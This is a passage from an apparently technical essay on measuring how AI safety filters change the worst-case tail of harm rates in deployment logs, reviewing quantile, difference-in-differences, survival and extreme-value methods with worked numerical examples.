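where $q_h(\tau \mid d)$ is the $\tau$ quantile of the outcome $h$ periods after someone sets the treatment to $d$. With $\tau = 0.99$ and $h = 4$, it would measure how a slightly stricter filter this week changes the 0.99 quantile of harm four weeks later. If the log is a single series for a whole product, that quantile describes its worst weeks, not its worst cells.

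As with the control variable, the effect on a quantile among observations with the same recorded characteristics can differ from the effect on the overall quantile. Wojciechowski keeps the overall quantile by using the controls only to adjust for selection:

1. Try a slope for the treatment, and choose the intercept so that a share $\tau$ of outcomes falls below the line.
2. Use a logit or probit model to predict from the controls which outcomes fall below it.
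3. Keep the slope for which the treatment is least related to the errors in those predictions.

In US data, a one-standard-deviation shock to credit risk persistently lowered the low quantiles of industrial production growth by 2 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points for the median and high quantiles. A filter's effect on harm rates might be similarly uneven, and an impulse response for the average would not show it.

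This study relies on controls instead of an instrument, so it assumes that, given the recorded controls, the treatment is unrelated to the hidden causes of the outcome. It also assumes rank similarity. The first assumption would fail if a developer acted on journalists' questions or staff reports that the log did not record. The study adapts Powell's generalised quantile regression, which has an instrumental version that might suit incident response better.

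*Semiparametric Inference for Dynamic Causal Effects from Observational Time Series* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an instrument and needs only one series. That would help when a developer changes a safeguard for every user at once, leaving no uncovered cells for comparison. The method uses the past record to predict harm $h$ weeks ahead, this week's strictness and this week's instrument. With one instrument and one treatment, the estimate is the average product of the harm and instrument prediction errors divided by the average product of the strictness and instrument prediction errors.

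The predictions can use more variables than there are weeks. To limit overfitting, the method predicts each block of time from other blocks and leaves a gap between them. Yu and colleagues studied 468 months of US data with 1,464 controls, using a published series of monetary policy shocks as the instrument. They found that, in the medium term, tighter policy reduced the number of homes builders started each month.

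The estimate is an average, so it would not show whether a filter reduced harm in the worst weeks. It covers only the first row of the table above and assumes that each extra unit of strictness has the same effect. It does not measure the effect of keeping a filter strict for months, or of a single change with later settings held fixed. If the developer adopted a new policy for responding to incidents, even the effect in the first row would change.

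### One instrument cannot separate several weeks of exposure

The instrument in a single series has to vary over time. Among cells, an app-store queue that delays one update shifts coverage over several weeks, but it provides only one comparison. Suppose a filter lowers the log harm rate by 0.2 in the week it is on, by 0.1 a week later and by 0.05 two weeks later. Coverage is 50 percentage points higher in regions with quick approval in week 1, 30 points higher in week 2 and 10 points higher in week 3. The difference in week 3's harm is then

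$$0.5 \times (-0.05) + 0.3 \times (-0.10) + 0.1 \times (-0.20) = -0.075.$$

Dividing this by the 10-point difference in week 3's coverage would give −0.75, an 82% cut in harm. The filter actually cuts harm by 37% in the week it is on, and three full weeks of coverage would cut it by 55%. The estimate is too large because the instrument also affected week 3's harm through the earlier weeks, so it is not a valid instrument for week 3's coverage alone.

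Comparing two approval speeds gives one equation with three unknown effects. Four speeds would give three equations, enough to find all three effects if they were the same in every cell and each speed shifted coverage in a different pattern. Two speeds are still enough to estimate the effect of quick approval itself, a 16% cut in week 3's harm, which may be what a developer needs when deciding whether to pay for faster releases.

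### Why lasting differences between cells do not cancel out

In a panel, an analyst follows the same cells, such as each product in each region, for many weeks. Some cells always have more harm than others. In a linear model for the average, differencing, which means subtracting one week's log rate from the next, removes these lasting differences. Galvao, Hounyo and Lin (2026), in *GMM for Panel Data Quantile Regression*, point out that differencing does not generally work for quantiles.

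Suppose weekly noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 log10 units without a filter and 0.2 with it, and the filter does not change the median. The filter then lowers each cell's 0.99 quantile by $2.326 \times 0.2 = 0.47$ log10 units, a 66% reduction. But a covered cell's change from the week before the filter to the week after has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.2^2} = 0.45$. The 0.99 quantile of these changes is +1.04, an elevenfold rise, compared with +1.32 for uncovered cells. The difference between these two quantiles, −0.28, is only about 60% of the filter's effect.

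An analyst therefore has to estimate a separate level for every cell at the quantile of interest. When the record is short, these estimates are uncertain, and their errors bias the estimated effect of the filter. Two papers from October 2026 address this problem in models with instruments.

Arellano, Higgins and Weidner (2026), in *Quantile Methods in Large Panels with Fixed Effects*, show that the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of observations per cell. One version of their correction works like the split-sample method for counting noise, but corrects the estimating equation and uses subsets with half the weeks. Leaving out one week at a time, a standard correction in smoother models, does not remove the main bias and can add a lot of noise. The bias is absent if the filter has the same effect at every quantile, but a quantile method is unnecessary in that case.

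Their model requires rank similarity only within a cell, given its lasting characteristics, so it would compare an image tool's weeks with each other and not with a chatbot's. This doesn't fully solve the image-filter problem, because the model also assumes that the filter has the same effect at a given quantile in every cell. That assumption is false if the filter cuts harm by 90% in image tools and 40% in chatbots. The analyst would have to estimate the effect separately for each type of product.

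Feedback is a more serious obstacle. Arellano and colleagues assume that a cell's observations are independent of each other, given the cell's lasting characteristics. This assumption fails if last week's harm influences this week's filter. The method is better suited to data without a time order, as in the paper's own application, which compares pupils within schools.

Galvao and colleagues allow for feedback. Their model can include last week's harm, and hidden causes can persist if their influence fades quickly enough. For each candidate effect, the method sets every cell's level so that the right share of its weeks falls below the predicted quantile. It then selects the effect for which the instruments are unrelated to whether a week falls below that quantile. A smooth curve replaces the sharp step between below and above, which lets standard software solve the problem.

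Older harm rates can serve as instruments only if information from two or more weeks ago does not help predict whether this week's harm will fall below its modelled quantile. An evasion trick that circulates for a month would violate this condition. The method also assumes that cells are independent, which is false if the trick spreads between products.

Both papers estimate the effect on a cell's own bad weeks, so the analyst would have to combine the estimated distributions of all cells to find the effect on the overall tail.

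### Are weekly logs long enough?

Arellano and colleagues' correction requires at least 100 observations in each subset for the 0.99 quantile. With half-length subsets, each cell would need at least 200 weeks of data. ChatGPT, which opened to the public on 30 November 2022, had existed for about 209 weeks by early December 2026, and most of its features are much newer.

Galvao and colleagues leave the $1/T$ bias uncorrected, but their theory makes it negligible by letting the number of weeks grow faster than the number of cells. They apply the method to monthly inflation in 27 countries and find that inflation depends more on its own recent past at the 0.25 quantile than at the 0.75 quantile, but both quantiles are far from 0.99. A log with 1,000 cells and 100 weeks has more cells than weeks, the opposite of what the theory requires, and each cell would have about one week above its own 0.99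 quantile.

Both methods assume that the distribution of a cell's harm rate changes only through the modelled causes, which may not hold even when the log is long. OpenAI has replaced ChatGPT's underlying model several times since 2022, and ChatGPT's users have changed too. If an analyst kept only the 26 weeks between two major releases, probably fewer than a third of cells would have even one week above their 0.99 quantile.

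Using days instead of weeks gives seven times as many observations, but each covers only a seventh of the traffic. A cell that averages seven harmful outputs a week averages one a day, and would record none on 37% of days. The 14 daily observations from a two-week surge would also carry nearly the same information as each other.

Han's model fits a typical deployment log better because it needs only a few weeks of data. But it also requires a new instrument every week and a variable like the weather, and most developers are unlikely to have either for long.

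### The time until the next serious incident

The analyst can avoid part of the loop by measuring how long each cell goes without a serious incident, instead of its weekly harm rate. Each cell's record ends at its first serious incident, so the developer's response to that incident cannot affect that cell's outcome. Responses to smaller warning signs and to incidents in other cells can still affect it.

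Comparing weekly incident rates among only the cells that haven't yet had an incident can understate a filter's effect. Suppose half the cells are fragile, with a 20% chance of an incident each week, and half are sturdy, with a 2% chance. A filter halves both chances. By the end of week 10, most of the fragile cells without the filter have had an incident and dropped out, while more of the fragile cells with the filter remain. In week 11, the chance of an incident is 4.1% among the remaining cells without the filter and 3.5% among those with it, so the filter seems to reduce the risk by only 14%.

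Comparing all the cells that started avoids this error. After ten weeks, 46% of the cells without the filter and 63% of those with it have had no incident. With the filter, the median time to an incident rises from 9 weeks to 18, and the time by which a tenth of cells have had one rises from one week to two. Such quantiles are useful when incidents are rare, because an analyst can find the early quantiles even if most cells have no incident before the log ends.

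Rollout timing can still depend on hidden causes. Han reports that Abbring and Van den Berg dealt with this in 2003 by modelling the time until treatment and the time until the outcome together. They used a mixed proportional hazard model, in which a cell's risk at any moment is a baseline risk multiplied by a treatment effect and a hidden factor specific to that cell. Heckman and Navarro developed a less restrictive model in 2007 for treatments whose timing people choose. Han's own model can also treat a first incident as permanent. The average outcome is then the share of cells that would have had an incident under each history of interventions.

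These methods would show whether a safeguard delays serious incidents, but not how bad those incidents are. A filter could double the time between incidents without changing the harm rate in the worst weeks.

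## What can be recovered without an instrument?

Many logs will contain no credible instrument. An analyst can still compare how harm changed in the cells that got a safeguard with how it changed in the cells that did not, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose log10 harm rates average 1.4 in the covered cells before a filter and 1.2 after it, while in the uncovered cells they rise from 1.0 to 1.1. The estimated effect is

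$$(1.2 - 1.4) - (1.1 - 1.0) = -0.3,$$

a cut of about 50%. This is correct if the covered cells would also have risen by 0.1 without the filter, an assumption called parallel trends. The estimate describes only the covered cells, but these include the incident cells that complier methods leave out.

Parallel trends can hold on one scale and fail on another. The typical uncovered cell rose from 10 to 12.6 harmful outputs per 100,000. A typical covered cell started at 25 and would have reached 32 if it had risen by the same ratio, or 28 if it had risen by the same amount.

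### From an average to a distribution

Assuming parallel trends in the average does not determine how spread out the covered cells' rates would have been without the filter, so it cannot give the 0.99 quantile they would have had. Suppose log rates are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in both groups before the filter. Afterwards, the standard deviation is 0.5 in the uncovered cells and 0.6 in the covered cells, whose 0.99 quantile is now 394 per 100,000. Some of the covered cells' extra spread would have appeared without the filter, but the assumption does not determine how much.

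Athey and Imbens (2002), in *Identification and Inference in Nonlinear Difference-In-Differences Models*, proposed an answer called changes-in-changes. For a covered cell that had a rate of 100 before the filter, it works like this:

1. Find where 100 ranked among the uncovered cells before the filter. The rank is 0.994.
2. Find the rate at that rank among the uncovered cells afterwards, which is 224.
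3. Use 224 as the cell's predicted rate without the filter.

Repeating this for every covered cell gives the whole missing distribution. Let $C$ stand for covered cells, $N$ for uncovered cells, 1 for the period before the filter and 2 for the period after it. The predicted distribution without the filter is

$$F^{0}_{C,2}(y) = F_{C,1}\big(F_{N,1}^{-1}(F_{N,2}(y))\big),$$

and the quantile effect on the covered cells is

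$$F_{C,2}^{-1}(q) - F_{N,2}^{-1}\big(F_{N,1}(F_{C,1}^{-1}(q))\big).$$

Other methods transfer the uncovered cells' change differently. An analyst could add the change in their average to every covered cell, or add the change at each quantile to the same quantile of the covered cells (quantile difference-in-differences). *Distributional Difference-in-Differences* (Hounyo, 2026) also describes a method that assumes parallel trends in the share of cells at or below each harm rate.

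| Change taken from the uncovered cells | Predicted 0.99 quantile without the filter | Apparent effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| In the average log rate | 269 | +46% |
| In the share of cells at or below each rate | 257 | +54% |
| At the same quantile | 460 | −14% |
| At the same harm rate (changes-in-changes) | 580 | −32% |

*Harmful outputs per 100,000 messages.*

An analyst could therefore conclude from the same log that the filter made the tail much worse or substantially better, depending on the assumption. Changes-in-changes assumes that cells with the same hidden riskiness have the same harm rate in a given period, regardless of group, and that riskier cells have higher rates. It also assumes that the distribution of riskiness within each group stays the same over time, though the riskiness of individual cells may change. If these assumptions hold for raw rates, they also hold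 for log rates, and vice versa. This is not true of quantile difference-in-differences, because it requires the effects of group and time to be additive on the chosen scale.

If harm rates are continuous and the log covers only one period before the filter and one after, the data can't contradict the assumptions of changes-in-changes. An analyst with a longer log can pretend the rollout happened earlier and check which method predicts the covered cells' actual rates. Changes-in-changes also requires uncovered cells with rates as high as the covered ones. In the example, only about 1 uncovered cell in 2,300 was above the covered cells' 0.99 quantile before the filter. If many cells share a rate of zero, Athey and Imbens' basic assumptions give only bounds.

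### A spike defeats all four methods

Suppose that in the week before the filter is introduced, an evasion trick raises harm tenfold in a tenth of the covered cells. The trick stops working the next week. The uncovered cells do not change, and the filter has no effect.

Since the uncovered cells stay the same, all four methods predict that the covered cells would have stayed at their spike-week rates. If the covered cells' usual log rates have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the useless filter appears to cut the average log rate by 0.1, which corresponds to a 21% lower rate. It also appears to cut the median by 12% and the 0.99 quantile by 74%. Parallel trends fails because the covered cells were about to return to their usual rates, and changes-in-changes fails because the distribution of riskiness among those cells was not stable.

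Choosing cells strictly by last week's rate causes a different problem for changes-in-changes. If the developer covers the worst 10%, every covered cell starts with a higher rate than every uncovered cell, so there are no uncovered cells with the same starting rates to compare against.

Governments also act after bad outcomes. *Dynamic Biases of Static Panel Data Estimators* (2024) gives air-pollution rules and forest protection in Brazil as examples. One possible remedy is to compare covered and uncovered cells that had the same harm rate just before the rollout. *When Do Treatment Changes Identify Causal Effects?* (2026) shows that this comparison and difference-in-differences rest on separate assumptions, and either set can fail where the other holds.

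Both fail if the developer considers last week's harm and also knows which products are usually risky. Suppose two cells were both at 1.9 last week, but one normally sits at 1.5 and the other at 1.2. The developer puts a useless filter on the usually riskier cell only. When both return to normal, the covered cell has twice the other's harm rate, so the filter seems to have doubled harm.

### Matching on recent harm and lasting differences

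Zhang (2026), in *Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity*, allows adoption to depend on both $X_i$, what the log records about cell $i$ just before the rollout, such as last week's harm, and $\alpha_i$, the cell's lasting hidden traits. Zhang assumes that among cells with the same $X_i$ and $\alpha_i$, coverage is unrelated to the harm that would occur without the safeguard.

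The analyst cannot see $\alpha_i$, but can look for cells with similar histories. The average squared difference between two histories is a poor guide because noise inflates it. With weekly noise of 0.4 log10 units, two cells with identical traits have an average squared difference of 0.32, while a lasting gap of 0.3 adds only 0.09. Zhang instead uses

$$\hat d_{ij} = \max_{k,l}\left|\frac{1}{T_0}\sum_{t}(Y_{kt}-Y_{lt})(Y_{it}-Y_{jt})\right|,$$

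where $T_0$ is the number of weeks before the rollout and $k$ and $l$ are any two other cells. Independent noise in different cells averages out of these products over a long history, but lasting differences remain. For each covered cell, the analyst finds uncovered cells with a small $\hat d_{ij}$ and a similar recent harm rate, and uses their later harm as the prediction. The full estimator also models each cell's chance of being covered, and gives the right answer in large samples if either that model or the harm predictions are right.

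When cells adopt in waves, the cells still waiting are a selected group, because a new surge would have brought their rollout forward. Zhang's method therefore predicts harm one step at a time, from the final week back to the week of adoption, and repeats the matching at each step.

In one simulation with 1,000 units and 20 earlier periods, Zhang's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 93.7% of the time, compared with 79.8% for difference-in-differences. The estimates were much noisier with 200 units, so the number of cells may matter more than the length of the log.

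Zhang also reanalysed US family-planning grants using data from 3,017 counties. Counties with higher recent fertility were more likely to get grants. After correcting for this selection on past outcomes, Zhang found a larger fall in fertility than the difference-in-differences estimate, so the correction does not always shrink an effect.

Zhang estimates averages, but the independence assumption applies to the whole distribution of harm. An analyst could therefore use the same matching to estimate the share of cells above 100 per 100,000, repeat this at other thresholds and calculate the quantiles from the results. This would still require some uncovered cells that resemble the worst covered ones, and there would be none if the rule always covered the worst 10%.

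The analyst must also assume that the developer did not act on unrecorded news about future harm. If staff see a new evasion trick on a forum and release a filter before harm rises, the filter will look less effective than it is, as also happens with the empirical Bayes correction. Zhang notes that handling such hidden causes typically requires more information, such as an instrument. If the staff had logged the warning they saw, the analyst could have matched on it.

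### Dropping parallel trends

Ishimaru (2026), in *Estimating Treatment Effects in Panel Data Without Parallel Trends*, also allows for a spike just before treatment, and recovers quantile effects directly. The method treats harm rates as noisy measurements of a cell's hidden type, $U$. The predicted distribution for covered cells without the safeguard is

$$F^0_{C,t}(y) = \int F_t(y \mid U=u)\, f(u \mid \text{covered})\,du.$$

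The first part describes how harm varies among cells of each type, which the analyst learns from uncovered cells. The second is the mix of types among covered cells, which comes from their records before the spike.

Suppose there are two types of cell, calm and volatile. In an earlier month, 10% of volatile cells and no calm cells had harm rates above 100 per 100,000. The share above 100 was 5% among covered cells, which later got the filter, and 1% among uncovered cells, so volatile cells make up half of the covered group and a tenth of the uncovered group. After the rollout, 20% of volatile cells and 1% of calm cells would be above 100 without the filter. The share among uncovered cells is therefore 2.9%, and the share among covered cells would have been $0.5 \times 20\% + 0.5 \times 1\% = 10.5\%$ without the filter. If the actual share among covered cells is 6%, the filter cut it by 43%.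 If we instead assumed parallel trends in these shares, we would predict a share of only 6.9% without the filter and estimate a cut of 13%.

In a real log, the analyst does not know the types in advance. The method infers them from how uncovered cells' rates vary together before, during and after the reference week (the last week before the rollout). Among cells of the same type, rates in these three periods must be independent of each other, though rates in different weeks of the earlier or later period may be related. Coverage may depend on the type and on the spike in the reference week. A trick that circulates for a month would violate the independence condition unless the analyst leaves longer gaps between the periods or makes the trick part of the type.

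If the type includes the trick, Ishimaru's method, unlike Zhang's, allows coverage to depend on a passing hidden cause that is already affecting harm. It does not help when coverage depends on a warning about a surge that has not begun. Each extra dimension of the type requires more data, and in general the type can have no more dimensions than there are periods before or after the reference week. Ishimaru applied the method to German workers who lost their jobs and found that their earnings loss nine years later was about half the difference-in-differences estimate.

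Rollouts in waves are harder for this method than for Zhang's. To study one wave, the analyst has to drop cells that adopted soon afterwards. If a hidden cause that changes over time determined when cells adopted, the remaining cells are no longer a fair comparison.

### Combining rollout waves

Even if the analyst estimates both distributions correctly for every wave, the overall tail effect depends on how the analyst combines them. Suppose a filter reaches five writing tools in the first wave and five companion products in the second. It halves harm in the writing tools and raises it by 20% in the companion products.

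| Wave | Without the filter | With the filter | 0.8 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tools | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | 40 → 20 |
| Companion products | 100, 200, 300, 400, 500 | 120, 240, 360, 480, 600 | 400 → 480 |
| All ten pooled | | | 300 → 360 |

*Invented harm rates per 100,000 messages.*

Averaging the two waves' effects on the log scale gives a 23% cut at the 0.8 quantile. Pooling the ten cells first gives a 20% rise, because the companion products make up the whole upper half of the pooled distribution. Both calculations weight the waves equally.

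Hounyo found such a reversal in data on teenage employment in 500 US counties after minimum-wage increases. At the 0.1 quantile of log employment, the average effect was −0.050 and the pooled effect was +0.068, both computed from the same estimated distributions and weights. Hounyo also proves that, if the waves' quantiles differ, those quantiles and the weights do not determine which effect is larger. An analyst who saves only each wave's effect therefore cannot calculate the pooled effect later.

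Hounyo says analysts should choose between the two calculations before they invert the distributions, but does not recommend either one. A developer that wants to know what happened to the worst cells overall needs the pooled effect. The average is useful for judging how the filter performs in a typical wave.

Some waves may be too compromised to include. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) proposes leaving out groups that violate parallel trends. In a simulation with a true effect of 1, as the data became more precise, the average over all groups stayed too high by 0.267, while the restricted estimate's bias shrank from 0.013 to zero. For a deployment log, this could mean dropping the emergency waves and keeping the scheduled ones. This would make the estimate more credible, but the emergency waves probably contain much of the tail.

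### When people know the rollout is coming

The last week before launch is a misleading baseline if users rush to misuse a feature before it closes, or if staff tighten safeguards early. Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, shows how this combines with a failure of parallel trends:

$$\text{effect} = \theta + \varphi - \delta.$$

Here $\theta$ is the difference-in-differences estimate, and $\varphi$ is how much knowing about the rollout changed harm in covered cells in the last week before launch. $\delta$ is the extra rise in harm after that week that covered cells would have had, relative to uncovered cells, without the rollout. All three are in log10 units. If $\theta$ is −0.30, a rush before launch added 0.10 ($\varphi = 0.10$), and trends are parallel ($\delta = 0$), the true effect is −0.20. That is a 37% cut in harm instead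 of 50%.

An analyst cannot determine $\varphi$ from the log alone. If covered cells rose by 0.10 more than uncovered cells in the last week before launch, either a rush or a difference in trends could explain it. The analyst can still try several values of $\varphi$, calculate the pre-launch trend gap that each implies, and assume that the gap after launch is no larger in either direction.

| Assumed $\varphi$ | Implied trend gap before launch | Range for the effect | Later gap that could cancel the effect |
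|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 (early tightening) | 0.20 | −0.60 to −0.20 | 2 times as large |
| 0 | 0.10 | −0.40 to −0.20 | 3 times as large |
| +0.10 (rush) | 0 | −0.20 | any multiple of zero is too small |
| +0.20 (bigger rush) | −0.10 | −0.20 to 0 | equally large |

*Log10 units, for an estimate of −0.30.*

The last column shows what Fenaroli calls a breakdown frontier, the combinations of anticipation and trend gaps at which a conclusion stops holding. The range can narrow if we assume some anticipation, as in the third row, because the anticipation explains a rise that would otherwise count against parallel trends.

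The same calculation can mislead after a spike. In the two-week example of the useless filter, the covered cells would have risen by 0.62 relative to the others going into the spike, and they fell by 0.62 afterwards. If an analyst allows a later gap as large as the earlier one, the estimated effect ranges from about −1.2 to 0, which just includes the true effect of zero. An analyst who allowed a gap only half as large would wrongly conclude that the filter worked.

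Fenaroli suggests using the period between announcement and launch to choose plausible values of $\varphi$. The US government announced Medicare's prescription-drug coverage about two years before it began, and data from that period suggested that people were putting off purchases. The conclusion that coverage raised spending held even when allowing for trend gaps as large as any before the reform. The method applies to averages, and the share of cells above a chosen harm rate is an average, so an analyst can use the method to study the tail.

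Staff who act early also make it hard to date the start of an intervention. If a quarter of the covered cells already had the filter in the "before" week, difference-in-differences would estimate an effect of −0.30 as about −0.22. Augustin, Gutknecht and Liu (2025), in *Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation*, correct for this by choosing comparison groups and periods that early action did not affect. They studied a computer-based exam system that Indonesia introduced to curb cheating, and estimated that about 15% of schools acted early in 2018 and up to 30% in 2019. They first check for parallel trends by comparing groups that have not yet adopted with groups that never do, then test for early changes in the groups about to adopt. In the Indonesian data, they found evidence of early action, but also some sign that trends had not been parallel.

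A developer's configuration records may show when each safeguard really came on, which would remove much of this guesswork. When staff or users knew about a rollout, an analyst should report:

- when the developer chose the cells, told staff, told users, and first switched the safeguard on in each cell;
- the estimated effect using a baseline from before both the incident and the announcement, beside the estimate using the last weeks before launch;
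- the range of effects for plausible amounts of anticipation, and the trend gap that would reverse the conclusion, for the share of cells above a high harm rate as well as for the average;
- any waves left out, and how many of the worst cells they contained.

The report should also count any extra harm between the safeguard's announcement and its launch. If people rush to misuse a feature before it closes, that harm is a result of the rollout.

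## How far into the tail can an estimate reach?

Even with a credible instrument or comparison group, an analyst may learn almost nothing about the worst cells, because a log contains few of them. In a log of 1,000 cells, about 50 lie above the 0.95 quantile, ten above the 0.99 and one above the 0.999. The ordinary estimate of the 0.999 quantile is the second-highest harm rate in the log.

Suppose the true 0.999 quantile is 354 per 100,000, and that among the worst cells, those with at least twice a given rate are a quarter as common. In nine logs out of ten, the second-highest rate would fall between 160 and 590. A comparison of two such quantiles is even less precise. If a developer randomly gave 1,000 cells a filter that halved every harm rate and left another 1,000 without it, the estimated change at the 0.999 quantile would fall between an 80% cut and a 26% rise in nine comparisons out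 of ten.

Estimates that use an instrument have even less tail data to draw on. In the app-store example, half of the 1,000 cells have quick approval, and half of all cells are compliers. To find the share of compliers above some rate with the filter on, the analyst compares how many cells in each group of 500 have the filter on and exceed that rate. At the compliers' 0.999 quantile, the two counts would differ on average by a quarter of a cell.

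Li and Castro-Camilo (2026), in *Tail-Calibrated Estimation of Extreme Quantile Treatment Effects*, distinguish three cases by how the expected number of observations beyond the quantile changes as the sample grows. If that number keeps growing, the ordinary estimate has roughly normal errors and the usual confidence intervals work. If it settles at a fixed number, those intervals fail, but special resampling methods can replace them. If it shrinks towards zero, the ordinary estimate is unreliable because few or no observations lie that far out. With 1,000 cells, the 0.95 quantile resembles the first case, the 0.999 quantile the second and the 0.9999 quantile the third.

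### Extending the tail beyond the data

To go further, an analyst has to assume that the tail keeps a regular shape. The usual assumption is regular variation, which says that for every $y > 0$

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{1-F(yt)}{1-F(t)} = y^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $1 - F(t)$ is the share of cells with a harm rate above $t$, and $\alpha$ is the tail index. Far enough out, multiplying a rate by $y$ always makes it rarer by the same factor. If $\alpha$ is 2, doubling the rate makes it four times as rare. If $\alpha$ is 1.5, doubling makes it only 2.8 times as rare, so a smaller index means a heavier tail. (Many papers use $1/\alpha$ instead and call it the extreme value index.)

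A tail that follows this rule exactly above some threshold $u$ is a Pareto tail. If a share $p$ of cells lies above $u$, any higher quantile is

$$F^{-1}(q) = u\left(\frac{p}{1-q}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Suppose the 0.95 quantile is 50 per 100,000. The 0.999 quantile is then $50 \times 50^{1/2} \approx 354$ if the tail index is 2, and $50 \times 50^{1/1.5} \approx 679$ if it is 1.5.

The classic estimator of the tail index $\alpha$ is Hill's. It divides each of the highest rates by the next rate below that group, then averages the natural logarithms of the results to estimate $1/\alpha$. If the five highest rates are 200, 120, 90, 75 and 64 and the next is 50, the average is 0.70, which gives a tail index of 1.4.

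With a true index of 2 and 50 cells above the threshold, the extrapolated 0.999 quantile would fall between about 230 and 580 in nine logs out of ten. That is only modestly better than the second-highest rate. Extrapolation is more useful at the 0.9999 quantile, which is usually higher than the rate of every cell in the log.

### Extreme quantile effects with an instrument

To use Hill's method, an analyst must know which cells belong to the distribution in question. With an instrument, nobody knows which covered cells are compliers. Sasaki and Wang (2024), in *Extreme Quantile Treatment Effects under Endogeneity*, therefore fit the tail to estimated distribution functions instead of individual observations. On a deployment log the method would work as follows:

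1. **Estimate both distributions.** For an on/off filter these are the compliers' distributions with and without it, $\hat F_1$ and $\hat F_0$, which the subtraction or weighting described earlier provides.
2. **Choose a threshold for each**, $u_1$ and $u_0$. Sasaki and Wang used the 0.975 quantile in their simulations.
3. **Fit a Pareto tail above each threshold.** If we plot the logarithm of the share of cells above $y$ against the logarithm of $y$, a Pareto tail is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. The estimate is a weighted average of that slope,

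$$\hat\alpha_j = -\frac{\int_{u_j}^{\infty} \log\left(\frac{1-\hat F_j(y)}{1-\hat F_j(u_j)}\right) w_j(y)\,dy}{\int_{u_j}^{\infty} \log\left(\frac{y}{u_j}\right) w_j(y)\,dy},$$

where the weight $w_j(y)$ shrinks as $y$ grows.

4. **Extrapolate and subtract:**

$$\widehat{QTE}(q) = u_1\left(\frac{1-\hat F_1(u_1)}{1-q}\right)^{1/\hat\alpha_1} - u_0\left(\frac{1-\hat F_0(u_0)}{1-q}\right)^{1/\hat\alpha_0}.$$

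5. **Subsample.** Draw many subsets of cells, each much smaller than the full log. Re-estimate the tail indices in each subset and recalculate the effect, keeping the thresholds and the shares above them from the full log. The spread of the results, rescaled for the smaller sample size, gives a confidence interval. Sasaki and Wang avoid the ordinary bootstrap because it performs poorly for tails.

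Formula (9) in the paper, which corresponds to step 4, misprints $\hat\alpha_0$ as $\hat\alpha_1$ in its second term. The paper's subsampling formula and proof use the correct $\hat\alpha_0$. Suppose the 0.95 quantile is 50 with and without a filter, and the tail index is 2 with the filter and 1.5 without it. The effect at the 0.999 quantile is then $354 - 679 = -325$, a cut of 48%, whereas the printed formula would give zero.

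The first step could in principle use distributions from a control function instead of compliers, because Sasaki and Wang require estimates of the two distributions whose errors are approximately Gaussian in large samples, along with some conditions on the tails. They also cover regression discontinuity designs, in which treatment depends on whether a score crosses a cut-off. A developer that adds a filter whenever a cell's harm rate passes 85 per 100,000 creates such a cut-off. Cells just below 85 then show what would have happened to cells just above it without the filter, including the spike. But the estimate applies only to cells near the cut-off, which may not be the worst ones.

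These estimates need a lot of data. In Sasaki and Wang's simulations, a third of the units were compliers and the true effect had a size of 1. At the most extreme quantile they tried, with 0.5% of compliers beyond it, the standard deviation of the estimates was more than 10 for samples of 2,500, 0.50 for samples of 5,000 and 0.35 for samples of 10,000. With a regression discontinuity and 10,000 units, it was 0.65. A log of 1,000 cells is smaller than any sample they tested.

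### Job training and the lowest earners

Sasaki and Wang applied their method to a job training experiment run under the US Job Training Partnership Act. The experiment assigned people to training at random, but some did not comply, so the assignment serves as an instrument for receiving training. Abadie and colleagues had found in the same data that training raised men's earnings only in the upper half of the distribution, while women had their largest proportional gains at low quantiles.

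In the new estimates, training significantly lowered log wages only in a narrow band at the bottom, between the 0.019 and 0.025 quantiles. The estimates between the 0.002 and 0.017 quantiles were also negative, but their 95% confidence intervals included zero, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain for the very lowest earners.

Sasaki and Wang suggest that the programme may have hurt the most disadvantaged people. That conclusion also assumes that people keep their ranks in the earnings distribution.

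### When the tail is not quite Pareto

In the worked example with filter strictness, the tail has a different shape. The logarithms of harm rates are normally distributed, with a larger spread at strictness 1 than at strictness 0. This distribution is not regularly varying, because the line in step 3 keeps getting steeper. The table shows what an analyst would get by fitting a Pareto tail above the 0.95 quantile, even with unlimited data.

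| | True value | Pareto extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 quantile at strictness 0 | 351 | 436 |
| 0.999 quantile at strictness 1 | 451 | 586 |
| Effect of the stricter filter | +100 | +149 |

*Harmful outputs per 100,000 messages.*

The analyst would correctly find that the stricter filter makes the tail worse, but would overstate the increase by half. The error grows further into the tail. At strictness 0, the extrapolated 0.99999 quantile is about 4,000, nearly three times the true value of 1,360.

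A higher threshold reduces this bias but leaves fewer cells to fit. Sasaki and Wang recommend a threshold high enough to make the bias negligible compared with the noise, and their theory excludes distributions that approach a Pareto shape very slowly. They also plotted the fitted tails against the estimated distributions and judged the fit reasonable. I would add estimates from several thresholds, since an effect that changes a lot between them depends on the assumed shape.

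Adding the same constant to every outcome can also change the estimate, even though the true quantile effect stays the same. *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out this flaw in an estimator from *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Deuber, Li and colleagues, 2021). Sasaki and Wang's formula has the same multiplicative form, so it shares the problem. An analyst should therefore fit the tail to raw harm rates rather than their logarithms, because on the log10 scale, switching from harm per 100,000 messages to harm per million adds 1 to every value and can change the estimate.

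False positives can shift raw rates too. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs, it adds about 100 per 100,000 outputs to every cell's rate. Suppose the true 0.95 quantile is 50 and the tail index is 2. The measured 0.95 quantile is then 150 and the measured 0.999 quantile is 454. Hill's method would give an index of 4.4 from the shifted rates, and the extrapolated 0.999 quantile would be only 362.

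Yu and colleagues extrapolate from the distance between two observed quantiles, so the constant cancels:

$$F^{-1}(1-\tau) \approx F^{-1}(1-a) + \big[F^{-1}(1-b) - F^{-1}(1-a)\big]\,\frac{(a/\tau)^{1/\alpha}-1}{(a/b)^{1/\alpha}-1}.$$

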